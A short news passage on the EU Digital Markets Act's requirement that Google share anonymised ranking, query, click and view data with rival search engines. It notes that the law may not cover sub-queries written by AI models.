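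The most detailed disclosure is meant for Google's competitors. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Google to give rival search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. The Commission has now specified the individual fields this data must include, according to another article in PPC Land. Google must anonymise any personal data first. The law refers to searches "generated by end users", so it may not cover the sub-queries that a model writes for them.
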